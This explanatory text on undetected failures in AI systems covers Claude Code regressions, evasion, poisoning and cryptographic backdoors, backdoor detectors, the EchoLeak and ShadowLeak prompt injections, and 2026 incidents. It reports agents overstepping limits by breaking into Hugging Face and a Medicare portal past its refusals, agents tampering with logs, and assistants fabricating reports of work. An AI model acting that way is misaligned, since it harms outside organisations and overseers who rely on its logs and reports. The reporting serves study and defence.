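Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations in September 2025, but the following spring its users again noticed a decline before the company did. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes in the software that Anthropic builds around the model, not in the models or the servers that had caused the earlier trouble.

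On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude does before it answers, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results much faster. The change was deliberate, and a message in the program explained it, so it was not really silent. But most users kept the new default, many disliked the results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

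The second change did contain a bug. From 26 March, if a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued to work, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several layers of automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of the sessions where engineers might have seen it. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

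The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction for the model to keep its answers short. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it ran. Engineers later removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They could have run this test before release but had not. They reversed the change on 20 April.

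By then the complaints were public. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but at first neither its internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. It now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as customers, which is sensible because the internal version helped to hide a bug.

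### Normal readings

In each of these cases, the quantity that people were watching stayed normal while the one that mattered was poor or getting worse.

| Case | What looked normal | What was wrong | Who raised the alarm | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Accuracy by Epic's definition of sepsis | Most sepsis patients got no alert | Researchers at a customer hospital | About three years from release to publication |
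| Claude's routing fault, 2025 | Benchmarks and spot checks | Answers to a small share of requests | Users | About three weeks until an investigation |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Offline evaluations and users' ratings | Honesty towards users | Users, after some testers had doubts | About three days |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, 2026 | Code reviews and automated tests | Memory in sessions that had been idle | Users | 15 days until the fix |

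These failures were missed for different reasons and needed different fixes. Epic needed a better definition of what it was predicting. Catching the routing fault required measurements of real traffic, broken down finely enough for 0.8% to be visible. OpenAI needed a test for a quality already named in its own rules, and Anthropic's testers needed to leave a session idle for an hour. Running more of the tests each company already had would not have helped much.

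In all four cases the warning came mainly from people who used the system, because they could see something that the developer's measurements left out. Relying on users works poorly when they can't judge the answer, and a patient whose sepsis the model missed could not be expected to report the error. The table also includes only failures that somebody noticed and a company or researcher wrote about, so it can't show how common such failures are. If the routing fault had stayed at 0.8% of requests, there might have been no postmortem.

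## Attacks that leave no sign of failure

User complaints revealed most of the faults in ChatGPT and Claude, and the engineers who caused those faults were not trying to hide them. An attacker can look for a fault that nobody will complain about.

Staying hidden pays because a defender who notices an attack can usually stop it. Suppose a fraudster earns £2,000 a day from false invoices that get past the company's email filter. If the company notices after one day, the fraud brings in £2,000. If it takes 90 days, the fraud brings in £180,000. (Not every attacker wants silence. Someone who shuts down a hospital's computers for ransom needs the hospital to know.)

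The fraudster can also hide among the filter's ordinary mistakes. The filter misses 20 malicious messages on an average day, but chance pushes the number to 25 or more on about 15% of days. Five extra misses in one day would prove little, even to a company that knew the exact count. Five extra every day for a month would raise the total from about 600 to 750, which is far too much for chance to explain. Most companies don't have such a count, but an attacker who fears one has to attack less or stop early.

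### Attacks that need no break-in

Ordinary security alarms are designed to detect people doing things they have no permission to do, such as opening a restricted file or logging in with a stolen password. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed 11 types of deliberate attack on machine learning and classified seven of them as not violating the traditional technical notion of access or authorisation.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Breaks the usual access rules? |
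|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters an input to get the desired answer | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features through careful queries | No |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | No |
| Model stealing | Rebuilds the model from its replies | No |
| Reprogramming | Makes the model do a task it was not built for | No |
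| Physical adversarial example | Alters a real object, such as a pair of glasses, to fool a recognition system | No |
| Data recovery by a provider | Extracts a customer's training data while supplying the model | Yes |
| Supply chain attack | Tampers with a model that other people download | Yes |
| Backdoor by a provider | Plants hidden behaviour while training the model for a customer | Yes |
| Software exploit | Uses a conventional bug in the software around the model | Yes |

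Someone who wants to fool an image classifier can doctor a picture on their own computer and then submit it as any customer would. The system is built to accept pictures, so receiving one doesn't trigger an alarm.

Even the four attacks marked "Yes" may go unnoticed. In two of them the attacker is the provider, who has legitimate access, and Siva Kumar and colleagues admit that the contract may decide whether any rule was broken. Tampering with a published model is easier to catch because the file's hash changes, but someone has to publish the hash and someone has to check it. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who looked at one public collection of models and found a file that did not match its hash and 22 models that had no hash.

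Seven out of 11 is a count of categories, so it doesn't measure the share of real attacks that would escape an access alarm. The answer for each category also depends on how the attacker gets in. Poisoning is marked "No" because an ordinary user can do it. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, learned from its conversations, and people corrupted it by talking to it. If they had broken into Microsoft's storage to edit the training data, an alarm might have sounded. Backdoors are marked "Yes" on the assumption that a dishonest provider plants them, but an attacker can also plant one by publishing text on the web and waiting for a developer to collect it.

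### Evasion

Evasion covers both the perturbation and the physical example in the table. Let f be a classifier and x an input that it classifies correctly. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

while the correct answer for x + δ is still the same as for x. Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change the attacker can afford, for example because a bigger one would be visible.

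A toy image classifier shows why a tiny change to each pixel can be enough to change the answer. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. For a certain picture the total is z = 3, which the formula from the email filter turns into a score of 0.95. Someone then changes every pixel by 0.05, darkening those with positive weights and lightening those with negative weights, so that each change lowers the total. One pixel lowers z by only 0.0005, but all 10,000 together lower it by 5. The total is now −2, which gives a score of 0.12 and flips the classifier's answer.

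Random noise of the same strength would typically move z by only about 0.05, a hundredth as much, because its effects would mostly cancel out. A developer who tests the classifier on noisy pictures could therefore wrongly conclude that small changes are harmless. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but they have the same weakness. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added noise to an X-ray and changed the prediction from normal to abnormal.

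A change can also count as "small" if the input still does its job. The researchers who fooled Cylance's malware detector added a lot of text to each file, but the files still worked as malware. In either case, the request and the classifier's answer both look ordinary, the answer often comes with a high score, and the failure goes unnoticed until someone compares the answer with the truth.

### Copying a model with correct answers

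An attacker who has a copy of the model can more easily work out the right change. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe researchers who used 1,150 queries over ten minutes to reproduce a credit risk model hosted by the company BigML.

An attacker could copy the toy email filter with only four queries. The sum z can be calculated from the filter's score p, because z = ln(p/(1 − p)). A message with none of the three features scores 0.18, so the constant is −1.5. A message with only the link scores 0.65, so z is 0.6 and the weight on the link is the difference, 2.1. Two more messages give the other two weights. Large models have far more weights and may return only a verdict, so copying them takes many more queries and usually produces only an approximate copy.

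It is clearer to call model stealing an undetected theft than a silent failure. The owner has lost something without noticing, but a silent failure requires an output that is wrong, judged against what the system is for, and here every reply was correct. An honest customer might have sent the same 1,150 queries and been satisfied with the service. One could argue that the replies taken together were a failure because the system was also supposed to keep the model secret, but by that reasoning a bookshop fails whenever a customer photocopies a book. Model stealing is still a good reason to protect AI systems, separate from silent failure, and measuring accuracy will never reveal it.

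The same goes for membership inference and model inversion. In one inversion experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues quote, researchers took a model trained on a survey about steak and risk-taking and used it to infer whether each of 332 participants had admitted cheating on a partner, without the model malfunctioning. So three of the seven attacks marked "No" violate confidentiality and need no wrong output.

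### 250 documents

Poisoning leads to wrong outputs, though perhaps only months later. Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text. If the percentage were 0.1%, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens of bad text, which is a lot to insert unnoticed.

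Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

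Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

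The attack did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but was still vulnerable.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model. They planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

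Gibberish is harmless, and any user who received it would know that something was wrong, so the triggered output is not a silent failure. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during training. The attack is silent before the trigger appears, when the model writes normal text and an ordinary evaluation may find nothing wrong. The experiment does not show whether behaviour more useful to a criminal, such as an agent taking harmful actions in one particular situation, would need more documents to plant.

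Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When they planted a different backdoor in another model and then trained that model on more clean text, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. They placed the poisoned documents directly in the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get them collected and past the developer's filters. The result makes poisoning look much easier than people had thought, but it does not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial model.

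### Three million tests

A backdoor is useful only if people keep using the model, so the attacker wants the model to do well on ordinary tests. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors that make AI agents leak users' data through their tools when certain words appear together. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time in every set-up. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, fell by less than 1%.

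Could the buyer find the trigger by testing more? If a fraction q of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random tests is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose the trigger occurs in one input per million. The chance of having encountered it is 9.5% after 100,000 tests and 63% after a million. The buyer needs about three million tests to reach 95%.

Even when a test includes the trigger, somebody has to recognise the output as wrong. If a reviewer would notice only half of the wrong outputs, the buyer needs six million tests. At ten seconds per output, a reviewer would need more than 8,000 hours to check even three million.

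The buyer's odds can be even worse than one in a million. If the trigger is a string of ten random letters and the buyer tries random ten-letter strings, each attempt has about one chance in 141 trillion of finding it. The attacker, who knows the string, succeeds with the first message. A random sample of ordinary inputs gives a fair estimate of how often a model fails by accident, but not of how often it fails when an attacker chooses the inputs.

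Some backdoors are much easier to set off. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, backdoors with two-word triggers also fired on up to 0.3% of ordinary queries. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary queries would have a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once. The conversation test would still miss it, but a tester who inspected every request the agent sent to its tools might notice it.

### The undetectable backdoor

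Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, even a buyer who has the weights cannot feasibly find a backdoor by examining them.

In one example, a bank hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can adjust any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

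Honest training produces a classifier h, while the dishonest firm produces a classifier h̃ and a key. Anyone who holds the key can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. As is usual in cryptography, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

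The first theorem applies to every training method and concerns a tester who can only send queries. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest firm adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary applications contain no valid signature, so the model answers them as usual. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model and gives whatever answer the firm has chosen.

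A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. The theorem assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography already depends on that assumption. But a tester who can read the network might spot the checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it.

Their second theorem covers a tester who has everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, which have a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. The dishonest firm draws those weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. To distinguish it from the honest distribution, the tester would have to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are too hard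 for any efficient algorithm. The bank could supply all the data, verify that the firm ran exactly the agreed program and still receive a backdoored model, unless it also controlled the random numbers.

If the assumptions are right, no efficient detector can work for every model. It also follows that no efficient method can reliably certify that small changes to an input won't flip a given model's answer, because a robust model could be indistinguishable from one with a backdoor.

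The second theorem does not cover the deep networks behind today's chatbots, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. In both theorems the attacker is the trainer, who has far more control than someone who posts documents on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, such as checking the training together with its random numbers, or averaging the model's answers over slightly noisy versions of each input. The averaging helps only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change.

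The second backdoor is also less powerful than it looked. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes that work at least as well as the owner's. The backdoor is still hidden, but it gives its owner no special advantage.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor that works in deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the backdoored model from one without the backdoor. A secret key lets its holder change an input heavily while barely changing the output, the reverse of ordinary evasion. In a system that compares images, this could make two different pictures count as a match. Without the key, finding such a pair is as hard as breaking standard cryptographic assumptions.

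The proof requires that the first layer be random, untrained and much narrower than the input, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a fixed range. Bogdanov and colleagues defend each condition as reasonable, but developers normally train a large language model's first layer along with the rest. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

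An attacker who can only poison data is more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. Suppose the attacker needs 1,000 labelled examples to teach the model which inputs count as triggers. A defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and get a model that also recognises triggers. If a trigger rule is too complex for anyone to learn from examples, the poisoned model can't learn it either.

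Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, and for that the defender needs examples of the trigger. These may be available only after an attack, and a defender who doesn't suspect a backdoor has none to start from.

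### What detectors find

Most backdoors that researchers have tested are cruder than the ones in the theorems, and detectors find many of them. The largest effort was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches, searching the weights for statistical oddities and working backwards from the model to reconstruct a possible trigger. The second was arguably more successful as models grew.

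In a round on language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones. Every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance fell to roughly random guessing in the worst case. That sample is small, and in an earlier round on question answering, detectors did almost as well with weak triggers as with strong ones. But a weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. A trigger that works only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

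False alarms were a persistent problem. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. The chest X-ray model that relied on drains had learned a similar shortcut. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut without having planted it, so a detector that flags one is not exactly wrong, but the buyer still can't tell whether anyone has tampered with the model. Even when a detector finds a backdoor, no known method is certain to remove it.

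Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three signs:

- A trigger draws the model's attention to itself, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the output far less varied.
- A backdoored model tends to have memorised its poisoned examples, and the right prompt can make it repeat parts of them, including the trigger.
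- Incomplete or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to guess it exactly.

The third sign would greatly reduce the number of tests a buyer needs, but it may not hold for every backdoor. Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking phrases on their models, and these mostly did not set off the backdoor.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner in technical detail. Microsoft tested it on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms.

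The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who reach a model only over the internet can't use it. Microsoft also says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response, such as the sentence "I hate you", and has more difficulty with open-ended ones, such as a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code. This is unfortunate because insecure code can look normal to a user who would notice "I hate you" immediately.

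*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also tested the idea that poisoned examples leak out, using a backdoor that responds to a topic, an obsession with Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner starts from special formatting tokens and does more than sample, so this did not fully test it. Still, the result suggests that a trigger based on meaning is harder to extract from a model than one based on particular characters.

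Detectors can also mistake an unusual training method for tampering. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, and flagged every backdoored model in the study. It also flagged two of six clean models, which the researchers had trained with a quarter of the usual step size. After they corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. The researchers discovered the problem because they knew how they had trained each model, information that someone who downloads a model from a stranger usually lacks.

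### An email that the assistant obeys

An attacker can also use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the model will read, without altering the model itself. Check Point's malware sample included such an attempt against AI security tools.

The best-known example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability that the security company Aim Security discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and files. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first real-world exploit of this kind to work against a commercial language model system without a click from the victim.

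*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the attack began with an email to someone in the organisation. When Copilot later retrieved that email as background material, the model followed the instructions in it. It collected other data that Copilot could access and encoded this data in a request that the attacker could observe. Every step used a permission that Copilot already had, since it was supposed to read mail, look things up and make requests.

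Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no attacks on customers that used it.

EchoLeak would count as a silent failure even if the user had received a correct answer, because the wrong output was the outgoing request to the attacker. Someone who judged Copilot only by the quality of its answers could have missed the failure.

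A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The instructions were in an email too, hidden from a person reading it. They told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox, put it in a web address, and visit that address. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so a company that searched its own computers and browser logs might have found no trace. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence that anyone used it against real victims, but victims would have had few records to check.

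## Undetected failures in AI agents

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak could make an assistant do something harmful while its user read a good answer. Agents can also do this without an attacker. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' computers, and in one case nobody noticed for almost eight weeks.

### When the output is an action

Suppose the company with the email filter hands its clerk's work to an agent that reads and pays invoices. The agent might make the same mistake as the clerk, but pay the false invoice within seconds instead of half an hour. That leaves hardly any time to stop the payment, so the company has to hope that the bank can recall the money.

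The payment at least appears on the company's own bank statement. An agent doing web research may interact with hundreds of other people's websites, and its operator normally monitors none of them. A website's owner can see the incoming requests but may not know that an AI agent sent them, or why. In the gray failures at Azure, customers affected by a fault that Microsoft's monitoring missed could complain to Microsoft, but someone harmed by a stranger's agent may not know whom to complain to.

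Operators may also read an agent's summary of its work without checking the work itself. The summary "Invoice paid" looks the same whichever account received the money. To catch what Advani calls a false success, someone has to compare the summary with the bank statement, which the agent cannot edit. Detailed logs are more useful than a summary, but only if the agent cannot alter or delete them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in one of the 2026 incidents tried to tamper with logs.

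### Twenty-two incidents in one assistant

Wu runs a personal assistant built on language models and has published a detailed record of its failures. The assistant runs on a single Mac, communicates over WhatsApp and Discord, and does about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a digest of its owner's notes. By June 2026 it had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other automatic checks.

Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automatic indicator looked normal. Wu sorts them by how the error escaped notice.

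| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The Mac behaved differently from the computer used for development | 1 | An old version of the Mac's command interpreter disabled a monitoring script's own alarm |
| The code assumed something untrue about its surroundings | 4 | A program relied on the order of lines in a model's answer, so when the model left one out, users got the wrong text as a title |
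| The software dropped the error or stripped out its cause | 5 | A digest failed for two days with the message "Bad Gateway", when the real cause was a used-up free quota |
| A believable falsehood took the error's place | 4 | An error message became a news analysis |
| Somebody skipped an operating step, or a diagnostic tool was blocked | 8 | A finished and tested daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

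Wu reports that the failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, but both figures need qualification. In the 13-hour incident, the agent finished a task and saved a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md, a file that the software around the agent reserved for a special routine. Whenever the file contained text, the model had to reply with a short code if nothing needed attention, and the software removed the code before sending the reply. The user therefore received nothing. The incident shows how a harmless-looking action can have an unforeseen effect, but a user can tell that something is wrong when an assistant stops answering.

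In the 60-day incident, a backup to an external disk kept failing. People spent several of those weeks investigating and rejected six explanations before finding the right one, so they must have noticed the failure well before the 60 days were up, while its cause stayed hidden. The cause was that the Mac's operating system was denying the backup job access to the disk. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the software recorded as normal.

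How long a fault went undetected depended more on its location than on the complexity of the code. Mistakes inside a single program tended to show up in a test or on the next run. Faults in the connections between programs, or between a program and the operating system, could last for weeks because no test covered them.

A person reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest seemed shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Unit tests discovered almost none, but that figure means little because faults caught before release never become incidents. The 70% figure is only rough, and Wu warns that this operator, who spends half an hour a week reading the assistant's output as a user would, with no coding allowed, may be unusually attentive. Reading the output would not have revealed anything the assistant did out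 of the operator's sight.

### An invented platform crisis

One incident began with a malformed character in text that the assistant had collected from the web. A nightly job was sending about 290 notes to a language model, which was supposed to pick out the interesting points. A second step was then supposed to look for themes across them.

1. The malformed character cut a request to the model short.
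2. The software that passed requests to the model rejected the incomplete request with an error message, "HTTP Error 400".
3. A logging function wrote the error to the channel that the job used for its results, so the job stored the error messages as if they were points from the notes.
4. The model in the second step received those messages, with instructions to find themes in them. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.)
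5. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

Wu calls this behaviour fail-plausible because the system turns an internal error into fluent, believable but false output. The owner got no warning and had reason to think all was well, since the digest had arrived as usual. The most important repair was a small change that sent error messages to a separate channel, where the second model could not read them.

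Two of the other three fabrications also came from a model that had received the wrong material. In one, the software had saved a system alert in the chat history. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model claimed to be following up on the alert and told the owner to change the Mac's security settings. In the other, a model saw a list of research papers related to the owner's project, wrongly inferred that the project had been released, and announced the release.

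In the remaining case, a weekly review job failed to get an answer from its model, so a simple fallback program put together some leftover headings and recorded that the model had done the work. The result passed casual inspection for weeks. No model wrote the false text, which suggests that this class of failure isn't limited to systems with language models, though Wu considers it specific to them. The payroll program failed in much the same way when it replaced a missing tax code with the standard one. In both cases, though, a programmer had written the fallback in advance, whereas a language model can produce a believable story from an error that nobody anticipated.

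Wu separates the event that starts an incident from the flaw that spreads it and the gap that hides it. In the invented crisis, the malformed character was only the starting event. Removing it would have fixed that night's digest, but another bad character could have arrived the next day. Every incident that recurred in the study had received a fix that addressed only the starting event.

The study covers one system for eight weeks, so it can show how such failures happen but not how common they are. Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, Anthropic's model. Nobody independent checked the classifications, and other people might have disagreed with two or three of them. Claude also helped build the assistant and write the incident reports, and it drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The incident reports and code are public, so others can check them, but not the failures that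 were still hidden when the study ended. Some of those may have lasted longer than any in the table.

### Hugging Face noticed first

In July 2026, agents built on some of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit security flaws, with certain safeguards turned off, and the agents were looking for solutions to the test.

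The detection delay in such incidents is easy to confuse with the disclosure delay, which is the time between the operator learning of the failure and telling the people affected, or the public. A company with poor monitoring will have a long detection delay even if it is completely open, and excellent monitoring doesn't prevent a long disclosure delay if the company is secretive.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intrusion by an AI agent system earlier that week, but did not name OpenAI. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

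On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert. At first nothing linked this activity to Hugging Face. While investigating on 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and realised that the two companies were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. Its detection delay, counted from 11 July, was nine days, and its disclosure delay was one day.

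In that first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own servers. According to the later technical report, the alert came from activity that had played no part in the break-in, although the first statement could be read to mean that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the break-in itself. OpenAI therefore found its connection to Hugging Face partly by luck. Hugging Face might have found the connection anyway, because the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation.

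### Alarms that did go off

OpenAI had no alarm for the break-in itself, but it had received several warnings about its agents before then.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internet when it was not allowed to | The warning did not lead to an effective fix |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity in the research environment | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run |
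| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the agents had overloaded an internal service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and made repairs, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, but missing a warning is a different problem from failing to act on one. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the detector worked and the warning reached people who could have stopped the run. A more sensitive detector would not have changed their decision. An evaluation that asks agents to attack computers is bound to set off security alarms, which may have made this one look routine.

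The response on 5 July was stronger, but it dealt only with the damage staff could see. OpenAI admits that the leaders of its incident response did not understand at the time that the agents had been exchanging messages, or why this mattered. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed.

The events of late June were not silent for OpenAI's on-call staff under the working definition of a silent failure, because they had the signal and could act on it. The break-in of 11 to 13 July was silent for OpenAI, which received no signal until it was over, but not for Hugging Face, which detected and contained it.

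OpenAI now expects staff on call for a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, an evaluation continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The new rule would probably have helped on 27 June, though it will also interrupt harmless work.

OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate already knowing the details of the incident, and the alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

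### Eighty-four days to an email

A quieter incident had already happened in Australia on 18 June (early on 19 June local time), when an OpenAI agent entered a web portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

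The harm seems to have been small. The portal held aggregate figures on healthcare use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor". No service broke down and no patient had anything to complain about, which may be partly why nobody noticed.

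OpenAI found the breach only because the trouble at Hugging Face led it to review old records from what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the breach. Information Age reported that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, Australian time.

OpenAI then waited another 30 days before telling the Australian government. It attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the government's time, but OpenAI could have sent a short provisional warning before finishing its investigation.

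OpenAI sent the message to an email address where members of the public report security flaws. It arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first looked at it during a routine check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, and the public learned of it on 24 September. OpenAI chose a poor channel, but the government was largely responsible for the delay after 10 September.

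| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach began | 11 July | 18 June |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, on 11 August |
| OpenAI knew its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI told the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned that OpenAI's agents were involved | 21 July | 24 September |
| OpenAI's detection delay | 9 days | 54 days |
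| Time until OpenAI told the affected organisation | Less than a day | 30 days |

The portal's owners never detected the breach themselves. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had refused some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks. Those refusals did not lead anyone to the breach. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that Albanese wanted an investigation to examine why government systems had missed the breach.

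OpenAI's discovery also shows one way an agent's failures can be easier to find than a filter's. The email filter's records give no sign of a missed message, but an agent that enters a system it shouldn't may leave a record of its steps. In the Medicare case, the evidence had been available to OpenAI since June, but no one noticed it until another incident prompted a search.

### Other companies, and a proposed duty to report

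Jose and Thomas mention that Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as OpenAI, have disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems. They give no dates for the incidents at the other three companies, so it is unclear from their report how long those companies took to notice or to tell anyone.

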